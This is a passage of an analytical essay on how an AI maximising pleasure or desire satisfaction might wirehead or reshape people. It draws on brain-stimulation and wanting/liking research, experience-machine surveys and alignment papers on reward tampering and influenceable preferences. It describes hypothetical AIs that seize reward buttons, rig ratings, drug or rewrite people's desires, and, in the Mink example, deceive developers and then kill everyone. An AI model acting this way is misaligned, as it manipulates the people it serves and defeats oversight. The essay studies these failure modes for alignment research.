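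The next day he asked for a higher setting, because he felt he needed to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that people should leave room for their moods to vary, so that they can experience good events as good. In a 2012 paper, Synofzik and two colleagues added that doctors have no duty to exceed a therapeutic setting because a patient wants it, just as patients do not decide how to set a pacemaker. They saw nothing necessarily wrong with raising someone's happiness this way, but they objected to the lack of evidence that it benefits people, the risk of serious harm, and the price. At the time, the system cost about $20,000 and the operation and hospital care another $50,000 to $100,000, with a new battery needed every three to five years.

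The patient gave in, but soon stopped coming to his check-ups, and his doctors lost track of him.

None of these objections would necessarily stop an AI with a hedonist standard. Its technology might make the price and the surgical risk negligible, and it would leave room for natural moods only if that produced more pleasure in the long run. It would look for the setting that gave this man the most pleasure, which seemed to be near 4 volts, rather than turn the current up as far as possible.

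### Stimulation without a button

An AI that wireheaded people would probably stimulate their brains continuously rather than make them press a button. The closest medical comparison is deep brain stimulation for severe depression, which usually runs continuously and has produced much less dramatic results than the button experiments.

Helen Mayberg and Andres Lozano first tried treating depression with implanted electrodes in 2003. Their first patient felt nothing at 9 volts from the lowest contact on the electrode. At 6 volts from the next contact, half a millimetre higher, she felt a sudden great calm, like noticing the first shoots of spring. The feeling vanished when they turned the current off. Other patients had similar experiences, but their depression lifted only gradually over the following months, without euphoria. Mayberg told Nautilus that she removes something that was troubling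 her patients and does not give them happiness. One woman went home and waited for the electrodes to make her feel intoxicated, until Mayberg explained that they would not.

Mayberg placed her electrodes in an area that seems to be overactive in depression. She expected that people with electrodes in the reward system itself would demand more and more current. Thomas Schläpfer, a psychiatrist whose group treats depression by stimulating the reward system, disagreed. He said that he had never seen even mild mania in these patients, and that too much current at worst made them tingle as if they had drunk too much coffee. Their electrodes were in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that rats will work to exhaustion to stimulate. Stimulating the same pathway can evidently make a rat press frantically for more without making a patient visibly euphoric, although the settings, the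 exact location and the control over the current all differed.

Even the effect on depression is uncertain. Several groups have reported rapid and lasting improvement from stimulating this bundle, and some patients relapsed quickly when the current stopped and recovered when it resumed. But Pallikaras and Shizgal report that longer randomised trials have not yet found a clear difference between real and sham stimulation. They also note that stimulant drugs, which boost dopamine, lift mood quickly but briefly and do not reliably relieve depression.

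The evidence so far does not show how long intense pleasure could last. Some rats pressed at the same rate every day for months, so the current still motivated them, but that does not show how it felt. Portenoy's patient kept trying to strengthen the current, which might mean that the pleasure was wearing off or only that she wanted more of it. Evidence from drugs does not settle the question either. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* finds little evidence that people usually come to like a drug less as they become addicted to it. The German patient reached 10, the top of his scale, during a brief test at 4 volts, which was too short to show whether he would still have given that rating a month later.

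## Wanting, liking and what a pleasure standard would maximise

The rats and patients who kept pressing for electric current may have wanted it much more than they enjoyed it. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, think the brain produces *wanting*, the motivational pull of a reward, separately from *liking*, the pleasure of receiving it. In ordinary life people mostly want what they like, so either is a decent measure of the other. But an AI that acted directly on brains could increase one without the other, and the result would depend on which one it counted as pleasure.

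### Rats that like sugar but do not want it

In the 1980s most neuroscientists, including Berridge, believed dopamine produced pleasure. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* credits the idea to Roy Wise, who thought the brain turns dopamine signals into pleasure and euphoria.

To test this, Berridge needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on how hard an animal worked for a reward, so he used facial expressions. Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats do much the same. Researchers can run a sweet solution directly into a rat's mouth and watch its face, so the rat does not have to seek or choose anything.

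Rats seem to enjoy sugar even without dopamine, which is evidence that dopamine doesn't produce pleasure. Drugs that block dopamine didn't change their expressions when they tasted sugar. Berridge's team then used a nerve poison to remove 98–99% of the dopamine from the nucleus accumbens and the nearby dorsal striatum. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, but they reacted normally when a sweet solution reached their mouths. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* reports that they could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and then gaped at it. A drug that makes food tastier without acting on dopamine increased their liking for another sweet taste.

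Raising dopamine increases wanting. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, rodents with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards, eat more and work harder for food, but their liking reactions do not reliably change.

People's own ratings fit the same pattern. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* reports that blocking dopamine or lowering its release made people want food, cocaine or heroin less, but they rated the pleasure as highly as before. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them.

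Wanting may not even require awareness. In a study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too low to affect their heart rate or blood pressure, and they felt nothing from it. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users in a similar study worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo.

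In 1993 Robinson and Berridge based a theory of addiction on the distinction between wanting and liking. They proposed that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to reminders of the drug for months or years. Wanting the drug then keeps growing even if liking it stays the same or falls. Someone in this condition would score very high on any test that measured pleasure by how hard a person works to get something.

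### Hedonic hotspots

Researchers have increased liking with drugs that imitate the brain's own opioids, but only by injecting them into a few small areas known as *hedonic hotspots*. Susana Peciña and Berridge injected one of these drugs at many points in the medial shell, a part of the rat's nucleus accumbens. The drug tripled the rats' liking reactions to sugar in a region of about one cubic millimetre near the front, reduced them in a region of similar size further back, and left them unchanged in the rest of the shell.

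*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that the same drug made rats eat two to eight times as much as usual wherever in the shell researchers injected it. An injection in the rear region therefore made rats eat more while apparently enjoying sugar less. An AI that judged pleasure by how much the rats ate would have wrongly concluded that their pleasure had increased.

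Electrodes may so often produce pressing without clear signs of delight partly because current spreads to whatever cells lie nearby, whereas liking seems to depend on the right chemistry in a very small place. The chemicals involved also depend on one another. *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced “Liking” in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals* (Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler, 2018) reports that a cannabis-like substance made by the brain increased liking, but not when opioids were also blocked.

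Researchers are still finding hotspots. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (Murata and Berridge, 2026) describes one in an area that receives smell signals, and *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot* (Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) reports one in mice. An AI trying to maximise liking would need a far better map of these hotspots than now exists.

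### Doubts about the distinction

Not everyone accepts Berridge and Robinson's account of dopamine. In 2016 the addiction researcher Nora Volkow and her colleagues were still writing that a weakened dopamine system dulls the brain's sensitivity to pleasure. Another rival view, in *Putting desire on a budget*, is that dopamine controls how much energy an animal will spend. Changing a rat's dopamine does not change which food it prefers when food is free, but more dopamine makes the rat work harder when its preferred food takes work to get. On this view dopamine makes the food neither more attractive nor more pleasant, so effort would still be a poor measure of pleasure.

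*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* objects that wanting normally follows from how rewarding something is. Cases where the two separate often involve drugs, disease or experiments that interfere with dopamine. This is a good reason not to assume that every human desire is a hidden compulsion. It is much less reassuring about an AI that can rewire brains, because the AI would be interfering artificially on a scale no experimenter has attempted.

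The use of facial expressions is easier to question. A rat that licks its lips might only be getting ready to swallow, and it can't tell us how the sugar tastes. Rats trained to dislike a sweet taste gape at it, so the expressions are not a fixed reflex to sweetness. The opioid drug increased eating at some brain sites without increasing liking expressions, so they don't simply measure appetite either. But these results show only that the expressions track how the brain evaluates a taste. If wanting can occur without awareness, as Robinson and Berridge believe, the process behind the expressions might too. They write "liking" with quotation marks when they mean the measurable reaction, and without them when they mean the conscious feeling.

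Human ratings reduce this worry for ordinary food and drugs, but it remains for hotspots because the experiments that located them used rodents. An AI that maximised activity in human hotspots would be assuming that the activity comes with the feeling of pleasure.

### What different measures of pleasure would lead to

An AI that measured pleasure by choice or effort would wrongly conclude that the cocaine users were enjoying themselves and that the rats without dopamine got no pleasure from sugar. The easiest way to raise this measure would be to intensify wanting, which could leave people working constantly for something they hardly enjoyed.

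Facial expressions and verbal reports have a different weakness, because an AI could produce them without producing the feeling, as in Yudkowsky's extreme case of molecular smiley faces. Even an honest report can be mistaken. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, describe an experiment in which men pointed to the more attractive of two photographed women. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Few of the men noticed, and those who did not readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

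| What the AI measures | Likely maximum | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice or effort | People who never stop working for one reward | Enjoyment, rest and whatever they neglect |
| Facial expressions | Permanent smiles | Any feeling behind them |
| Verbal reports | People who always give the top rating | Any assurance that the rating is true |
| Reward signals | Brains or simple digital minds with the signal at its highest value | Liking, if the signal only drives wanting |
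| Liking itself | Constant pleasure attached to some trivial sensation | Objects, activities and relationships |

Muehlhauser and Helm, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this neuroscience to argue that human values are too complex to specify easily. They relied on the idea that hedonic hotspots add what Berridge and a colleague call a "pleasure gloss" to otherwise neutral sensations, and that pleasure is not itself a sensation. A machine told to maximise human pleasure could therefore add the strongest possible gloss to everything people sense. It could also restructure their brains so that the gloss applied to one experience it could easily provide, such as lying still on the ground.

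Muehlhauser and Helm argue that if the machine's definition of pleasure covered any reward signal, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds and raise each one's signal to the highest possible number. Such a definition would include a digital counter that nobody had shown to involve any feeling.

The hotspot experiments support only part of this. They increased liking for a taste already in the rat's mouth and did not show how strong liking can become. An AI might need to give people something to like, although lying on the ground might be enough.

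Muehlhauser and Helm also imagined a machine that follows a precise definition literally. A standard learned in training might instead combine several measures. Requiring people to choose a state, enjoy it and say so would rule out compulsions they don't enjoy and smiles that express no feeling, but it would not by itself bring back friendship or work.

### The hedonist's defence

Muehlhauser and Helm take people's dislike of worlds of maximal pleasure as evidence that people value other things too. A hedonist would accept the bottom row of the table but deny that anything good for people is missing. On this view, winning a Nobel Prize or having friends makes a life better only because of effects such as the pleasure it causes. Someone who had more pleasure than friends could provide would lose nothing by being alone, and would not feel lonely.

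Hedonists can also reject much of what makes wireheading look horrible. The woman who could not stop using her thalamic stimulator seems to have had strong wanting and little enjoyment, which hedonism does not recommend. Hedonists can therefore use the neuroscience to argue that the best-known cases of wireheading are not cases of maximal pleasure.

Defenders of a pleasure standard still have to explain why most people would refuse pleasure even when nothing compulsive is involved. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined people floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, having whatever experiences they liked. In a later version, friendly aliens supply the machines, other people can use them too, and users forget that they ever plugged in. Nozick expected people to refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this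 does not prove that reality is good for them. The argument has to be that the best explanation of why so many people care about reality is that it is good for them.

The philosopher Matthew Silverstein replies that pleasure shapes all our desires, so even the wish to stay in reality comes from pleasure. But if wanting can grow without liking, as it seems to in addiction, some desires do not follow pleasure. Most hedonists have instead argued that people's answers about the experience machine are unreliable.

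### Surveys about the experience machine

Several philosophers have tested this by changing Nozick's story. The Chronicle of Higher Education describes a study in which Felipe De Brigard told American students that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. Dan Weijers surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) and Americans online for *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Cosker-Rowland changed one of Weijers's scenarios to make the two lives equally pleasant.

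| Situation | People asked | Chose the machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nozick's offer | 79 | 16% |
| Already inside, real life not described | 24 | 46% |
| Already inside, real life in a maximum-security prison | 24 | 87% |
| Already inside, real life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Advice to a stranger, machine more enjoyable | about 80 | 55% |
| Advice to a stranger, both lives equally enjoyable | 81 | 10% |
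| Weijers's later offer | 140 | 42% |
| The same offer, with family and friends also in machines | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they already have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call such a preference *status quo bias* when it is irrational. De Brigard's *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) suggests that people's dislike of risk may also play a part. His original groups were very small, so the 46% is compatible with a true figure between about 28% and 65%. His scenarios also bias answers in the other direction, because the machine is now the status quo.

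Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. His students advised a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. A small majority thought Boris should choose the machine. Support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's version. Weijers attributes 16 of these points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for someone else, and 12 to Boris's divided past. By his figures, attachment to the current situation explains a modest part of the difference, unless choosing for a stranger also weakens that attachment. Weijers concluded that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories such as hedonism.

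People also find it hard to accept the story's assumptions. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that ignored the set-up, such as a worry that the machine might malfunction. Others mentioned responsibilities to their families. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr found evidence against the claim that philosophers' training protects them from such mistakes. Among people who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of non-philosophers had misread or embellished the story.

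Cosker-Rowland objects that Boris's machine was far more enjoyable than his real life. Someone might think that reality matters but that this much pleasure matters more. De Brigard's results fit this view, since many more people stayed in the machine when their real life was in prison than when they were really rich and living in Monaco. When both of Boris's lives were equally enjoyable, 73 of 81 people chose reality for him.

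This is the best survey evidence against hedonism, but the questionnaire didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. But only one of the 73 said in their explanation that it made no difference, and most said that reality mattered in itself. A hedonist with some doubt about hedonism also has a reason to choose reality when they would lose no pleasure by it, in case it is worth something. The result therefore shows that people give reality some value, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it.

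Weijers's later survey suggests that much of this value comes from other people. His machine supplied enhanced versions of a user's friends and family, but more than half of participants still refused it. Two thirds accepted when he added that their real friends and family had all moved into their own machines, so refusing would not keep them together. If an AI wireheaded almost everyone, the remaining people would be in a similar position, and their willingness to join would be poor evidence that they thought this outcome was good for the world.

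In what may be the most relevant comparison, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced Nozick's experience machine with a pill in 2018, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the two cases should not be compared, because the pill changes how people feel without cutting them off from the real world. But an AI that added a pleasure gloss to ordinary sensations would act like the pill, so people might object to it less than Nozick's machine would suggest. An AI that attached all their pleasure to lying on the ground would offer much less than either, since even Nozick's machine provides the experience of friends and achievements.

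## Changing people so that they are easier to satisfy

If welfare consists of getting what one wants, an AI can raise it without giving anyone pleasure, either by satisfying people's desires or by changing those desires to fit the world as it is. A family that longs to live by the sea needs a house and a job on the coast. An AI that could edit brains as easily as text might need almost no resources to remove the longing instead.

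### How an AI might count desires

Suppose a woman has 100 desires, all equally strong, and 60 of them are satisfied. The AI's actions toward her depend on how it turns these facts into a score. In the table, an ordinary desire has a strength of 1. A trivial desire, such as wanting seven to be a prime number, has a strength of 0.01, and an overwhelming desire has a strength of 1,000. The AI makes sure that any desire it adds is satisfied.

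| Score | Now | Satisfy the other 40 | Delete the other 40 | Add 1,000 trivial desires | Add one overwhelming desire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share satisfied | 60% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 60% |
| Number satisfied | 60 | 100 | 60 | 1,060 | 61 |
| Satisfied minus unsatisfied | 20 | 100 | 60 | 1,020 | 21 |
| Total strength satisfied | 60 | 100 | 60 | 70 | 1,060 |

An AI that goes by the share of desires satisfied gives the woman a perfect score whether it satisfies her other 40 desires or deletes them, so it picks whichever takes fewer resources. Deletion is slightly less effective if the AI stops short of 100%. To reach 80%, it must satisfy 20 desires or delete 25, so deletion saves resources only if deleting a desire takes less than four fifths of the resources needed to satisfy one. Once she is at 100%, the AI can save more by deleting the desires that take the most resources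 to keep satisfied. It has to leave her one desire, because the share is undefined for someone who wants nothing, but a woman who wants only to go on breathing scores as high as one who has achieved a hundred ambitions.

If a person has 40 frustrated desires and an AI's score is the number of her desires that are satisfied, deleting the frustrated ones doesn't raise the score. But the AI can raise it by giving her new desires that are already satisfied, such as a desire that 7 be a prime number. There are infinitely many primes, so the AI can keep adding these desires until her brain has no room for more. It has little reason to deal with her 40 real frustrations, because satisfying one of them adds no more to the score than another desire about a prime number does.

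Subtracting unsatisfied desires from the score makes them matter more. Satisfying one is then worth 2 points and deleting one is worth 1, so the AI deletes a desire only if that takes less than half the resources needed to satisfy it. The AI can still gain 1 point for each desire about prime numbers that it gives people.

If desires are weighted by strength, satisfying weak desires about prime numbers counts for almost nothing, but the AI then does best by giving a person one overwhelming desire for something they will always have. Parfit's imaginary drug works this way, by creating a strong daily craving that is always met.

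A desire to stay as she is would not protect her under any of these rules, because it is one desire among 100 and overriding it lowers the score by only a point or two. It would protect her only if the AI treated it as a veto. But an absolute veto on changing desires would also rule out changes that people ask for. Many smokers want to lose their craving for cigarettes, and some people pay therapists to help them stop wanting things that make them miserable.

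### The preference-changing drug

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant reach this problem by looking at attempts to stop an AI from wireheading itself. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, a capable AI will try to take control of the button. Replacing the button with a black box inside the AI that issues rewards does not help, because the AI then tries to hack the box. Daniel Dewey's solution was to have the AI run the expected outcome of each plan through the current box before acting. The box would then give a low score to a plan to hack it.

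Protecting the AI's scoring system from tampering doesn't stop the AI from changing the people whose satisfaction it measures. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. If the AI's goal is for people to get what they want, it can earn a high score by giving everyone the drug, without tampering with the scoring system. The AI hasn't deceived itself, since the people who take the drug do get what they want.

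Demski and Garrabrant remark that anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked. They suggest that changing people's preferences could be a case of extremal Goodhart, since ordinary actions don't affect those preferences but the highest-scoring actions might. It could also be causal Goodhart, because the AI's intervention breaks the usual link between satisfying people and doing what its designers wanted. They leave open whether it is a separate type of Goodhart.

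One possible remedy is to get feedback about a situation from outside it. Someone who has taken the drug is a poor judge of whether to take it, so the AI could ask someone who hasn't. Demski and Garrabrant credit the general idea to Everitt and colleagues, who showed that an AI can learn correct values from partly corrupted feedback if the feedback on each state comes from other states. But an outside judge may know too little. For example, a person who has never had children has to guess how having them would change what they care about.

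### Ruling out rigged evidence

An AI that learns what people want from their reactions can also make its job easier by influencing those reactions. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes a constraint to stop this.

Suppose an AI thinks a man is equally likely to like or hate quiet evenings. It can arrange a quiet evening, which he will rate 1 if he likes it and 0 if he doesn't, so it expects a rating of 0.5. But it can also tamper with the rating so that it is always 1. An AI that treats the rating as accurate will then conclude that he likes quiet evenings, so it values the plan with tampering at 1 and the plan without it at 0.5.

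Everitt and Hutter allow the AI to take an action only if the ratings it predicts match its current beliefs about the person's preferences. Those beliefs imply a rating of 1 half the time, but the AI predicts a rating of 1 every time after tampering, so the constraint forbids tampering. The constraint allows the honest plan, which the AI can still learn from. The AI's confidence that the man likes quiet evenings will go from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, but its expected value remains 0.5.

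Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge for milk. Deciding to look should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. The constraint is closely related to *conservation of expected ethics*, a principle Armstrong proposed in 2015. Everitt and Hutter prove that an AI that obeys the constraint chooses actions for their effect on the world and gains nothing by inflating the rating.

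In their model, the man's true preferences never change, and the AI can corrupt only the evidence about them. The constraint would probably also forbid the preference-changing drug, because the AI would predict far better ratings after the drug than its beliefs about the man's present preferences imply. For the same reason, it would forbid much harmless influence. If the AI thinks he has no interest in chess but predicts that a year of lessons would make him love it, it would not be allowed to offer him the lessons.

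The designers also have to supply the AI's initial beliefs about what people might want, and these must agree with the ratings it expects when nobody has tampered with anything. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably. The constraint makes the AI treat the evidence honestly, but it does not ensure that the AI starts from a sensible range of possibilities.

### Letting people as they are now judge the future

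Hibbard revised his AI design so that present people, rather than future ones, judge the future. In the first version, the AI predicts the future and uses a model of each person as they would be then to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. It maximises the average rating, which it can raise by altering people. In the revised version, the ratings come from models of people as they are now, so altering people no longer helps. Each model explores a simulation of the future, with sound and moving pictures, before rating it.

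Only people alive when the AI starts give ratings, so the AI also gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. Hibbard gives dead people a rating of zero instead of dropping them from the average. Suppose three people rate their lives at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which averages 0.6. If the AI dropped dead people from the average, killing the third person would raise it to 0.85. Because the AI counts that person as a zero instead, killing them lowers the average to 0.57.

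With these rules, the woman with 100 desires is much safer. The AI would show her a future in which she wants only to breathe, and she would presumably rate it near zero.

The protection depends on what she notices. Hibbard's judges explore only a short stretch of each future, and the people in it might look contented without showing how the AI made them so. The AI would also search a vast number of futures for the ones that appeal most to these judges. Demski and Garrabrant warn that people can't reliably judge proposals that have been heavily optimised to look good to them.

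The greater drawback of judging by present preferences is that AIs would keep using them even after people's values change. Hibbard himself thinks people will become richer, better educated and more intelligent, and will regard it as a catastrophe if AIs still run the world according to people's old values. He asks whether anyone today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. Children have even less say, because the design lets parents or guardians give ratings for those too young to judge.

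Hibbard proposes redefining the AI's goal periodically, perhaps at every step, to match whatever people value by then. He builds these updates into the AI's definition, so they happen whether or not its current goal favours them. But an AI that foresaw the next update would have a reason to influence it. If it were serving the values people held in 2026 and knew that from 2027 it would serve whatever they valued then, it could protect its current goal by keeping them from changing their minds.

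### Preferences that change under influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model the problem in general terms. At each step, a person's *cognitive state*, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines how the AI's actions are scored, and those actions affect which state the person is in next. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no plan is best by the standards of every state the person could reach.

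In one of their examples, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out not wanting to see them and scores each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at +100. If the AI stops, he goes back to his old self. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0 and the AI plans for ten steps.

| Who does the scoring | Never show them | Always show them |
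| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob as he is at each step | 0 | 800 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 0 | −1,000 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 0 | 1,000 |

The 800 consists of one score of −100 and nine of +100. Over *T* steps the total is 100(*T* − 2), so converting Bob gives a positive total from the third step onwards. An AI that looked only one step ahead would leave him alone. But Carroll and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, an AI that adds up people's scores at each step will always have a reason to influence them if it plans far enough ahead. Shortening its planning horizon can create incentives for other kinds of influence. For a superintelligence planning over millions of years, one early objection from Bob would barely change the total.

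They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to scoring Bob as he is at each step, because these systems count each click when the user makes it. This creates the same incentive that researchers later found when they trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings.

Scoring by Bob's initial preferences protects him here, but only because he starts out sceptical. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will show him conspiracy theories forever, even though he would lose interest if it stopped. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. In a similar example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging them, although he would later have questioned them.

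It isn't always obvious which of a person's preferences an AI should follow. In one case, Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health until she was happy with her diet. In another case, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him, as he now wants, but he would then dislike a poet's life and regret having been pushed.

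Carroll and colleagues point out that the AI's influence can look desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. Suppose that Bob hates exercise until he is fit, then enjoys it, and loses the enjoyment whenever he stops. The scores could be the same as before, but many people would now want the AI to get him started. A rule based only on the scores can't distinguish the two cases.

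An AI can even make people worse off by the standards of every version of themselves. Carroll and colleagues note that if an AI adds up the scores a person gives at each moment, it may select a plan that the person would not consider best in any of their possible states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug makes a woman easier to please but makes her life dull, and that it works for one day at a time. Without the drug, she scores a good day at 10 and a dull day at 5. On the drug, she scores a good day at 100 and a dull day at 90. She would choose good days in both states. But ten good days without the drug total 100, while ten dull days with it total 815, because she scores the first day at 5 by her undrugged standards and the other nine at 90. The AI therefore chooses the drug because it raises her scores, even though it makes her days worse.

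Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. They conclude that each either risks causing unwanted influence or is so cautious that the AI may do nothing in many settings.

The cautious option would be even more restrictive for a superintelligence. Suppose it may change someone only if every version of that person it could produce would approve. The more versions it can produce, the more likely one of them is to object, and an AI that could rewrite brains at will could produce a version that objects to any given change. It would then have to leave people as they are. That would be much better for them than a life of wanting only to breathe, but it would also rule out help that nearly everyone would welcome.

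Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a settled theory of whose preferences count. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that nobody can build a good assistant without such a theory. It is less reassuring about an AI that optimises strongly. Derek can ignore a friend who urges him to write poetry, but such an AI could have much more influence over him.

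### Protecting people's control over their lives

Developers could avoid choosing among a person's preferences by having the AI protect the person's ability to form and pursue them. Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI built to do what people intend will tend to change what they intend, because this eventually becomes the simplest way to succeed. They don't expect people to notice, because feeling in control is a poor guide to being in control, and an AI could preserve the feeling while making more and more of the decisions.

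They therefore want developers to treat preserving long-term agency as a separate goal and penalise its loss directly, even at some economic cost. The AI would then be penalised for deleting the woman's 40 unsatisfied desires if doing so reduced what she could later do, no matter how satisfied it left her. She would still be free to change her mind about what she wants.

But someone has to work out how each action will affect people's future control over their lives. Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge that doing this for large numbers of people would take a lot of computation. They also think AIs, not humans, will increasingly have to make these evaluations. The AI would then protect agency as it understood the term, and its understanding could differ from people's, just as its idea of welfare could.

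### An AI with tastes of its own

An AI might also change people because it prefers the changed version. If it scores people by the share of their desires that are satisfied, a huge variety of possible people would score 100%. The AI can then choose among them by how few resources they require, or by any slight preference it has about what people should be like.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might edit humanity to suit its own tastes, much as people might edit nature. The comparison supports the claim that one can want to preserve something and also want to change it. It is weaker evidence that the changes would be horrible. People would remove parasites from nature mainly to spare their victims, and an AI that edited humans for similar reasons might begin by removing cruelty, which many humans would be glad to lose.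 Dog breeding may be a closer parallel. Breeders have given pugs flat faces because people find them appealing, and many pugs struggle to breathe as a result, even though their owners are often devoted to them.

Oliver Habryka went further, suggesting that an AI would prefer an exaggerated ideal of a human. He called this ideal a *superstimulus*, something that provokes a stronger response than the real thing it resembles. He thought that few minds that fit this ideal would count as human by his own standards, though they might by the AI's. So an AI could follow its concept of a human and still regard existing humans as poor examples of it.

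Demski and Garrabrant point out that an AI learning what humans want must first identify the humans, and they warn that merely decent statistical recognition could lead back to wireheading. If the AI can alter whatever it recognises as human, it can make things that are easy to satisfy and that it recognises as human. Judging the future by present people's preferences would not help if the AI was wrong about which things were people.

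Yudkowsky and Soares's book imagines a chatbot called Mink, whose developers train it to keep users engaged in conversation, to show how strange an AI's tastes could become. Scott Alexander describes several versions of Mink in his review for the blog Astral Codex Ten. In the simplest, which the book presents as a toy example, a superintelligent Mink keeps people in cages and makes them chat around the clock and express constant delight, whether or not they feel it.

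The other versions add complications:

- Mink prefers artificial conversation partners to real ones, as some men prefer anime characters to real women. It kills everyone and talks to AIs that it has designed to be perfectly engaged.
- Strange strings of text set off Mink's sense of engagement more strongly than conversation does, much as opioids affect people more strongly than ordinary rewards. Its artificial partners send it such strings forever.
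- Mink comes to prefer angry partners to happy ones, for no reason that anyone could have predicted.

Mink's developers would have trouble discovering any of this beforehand. While they still controlled it, Mink would say that it wanted good conversations with people, because that kept the company happy.

Mink has no goal about human welfare, so its story doesn't directly show what an AI with a small welfare term would do. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to argue that training can produce goals as far from its target as modern human desires are from having as many children as possible. Their argument rests largely on this analogy with evolution, but developers can test and retrain a model in ways that evolution never could. If the analogy does hold, it also weakens the prediction that an AI would make people easy to satisfy. An AI that gave its own tastes more weight than human welfare might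 change people in ways that neither satisfied them nor were good for them on anyone's theory of welfare, as Mink does when it fills its world with angry partners.

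## Altered people who approve of their alteration

An AI that changes people can also make them glad that it did. If it deletes a family's longing to live by the sea, they will probably say afterwards that they like living inland and don't want the longing back. This is a *self-validating modification*, a change that causes the person changed to approve of it. Such modifications are a problem for any plan to keep an AI safe by letting it do only what people accept, because the AI could make the change first and get their acceptance later.

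Parents, doctors and governments also do things to people who approve only afterwards. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such approval counts.

### Parfit's addict

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines a drug that causes a strong craving every morning, which the next injection satisfies. The addict always regrets his addiction, though much less strongly than he craves the drug. He therefore prefers a life without the addiction, both before and after it begins. Parfit calls such preferences about one's life as a whole *global*, and a theory that counts only global preferences doesn't imply that the drug improves the addict's life.

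Parfit rejects the simpler solution of ignoring any desire that a person would rather not have. People in agony would rather not have their desire for the agony to stop, so this rule would absurdly imply that agony isn't bad for them.

Suppose the drug also removes the regret. The blog post *global preferences* (2005) argues that people can be better off never having acquired a desire, however strong, and considers asking them which situation they would prefer. But this man would give opposite answers before and after the injection.

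Parfit discusses a harmless case of the same kind. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would not regret either choice. If a lack of regret showed that the chosen evening was better, each evening would be better than the other. He concludes that one must also count the preferences he would have had after the other choice, and compare their strength. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read *King Lear*, then reading is the better choice. This test is sensible for two ordinary evenings, but an AI that can control how glad people feel could make any alteration rank best by making people ecstatic about it.

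### Wanting only what is available

An AI could also get people to approve without touching their brains. It could close the coast to the family and wait until they stopped caring about the sea. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, the social theorist Jon Elster called preferences that shrink to fit a person's options *adaptive preferences*. He argued that a society shouldn't assume people are doing well just because such preferences are satisfied. He distinguished them from desires that people deliberately train in themselves, as the Stoics recommended, because people usually adapt to their limits without noticing.

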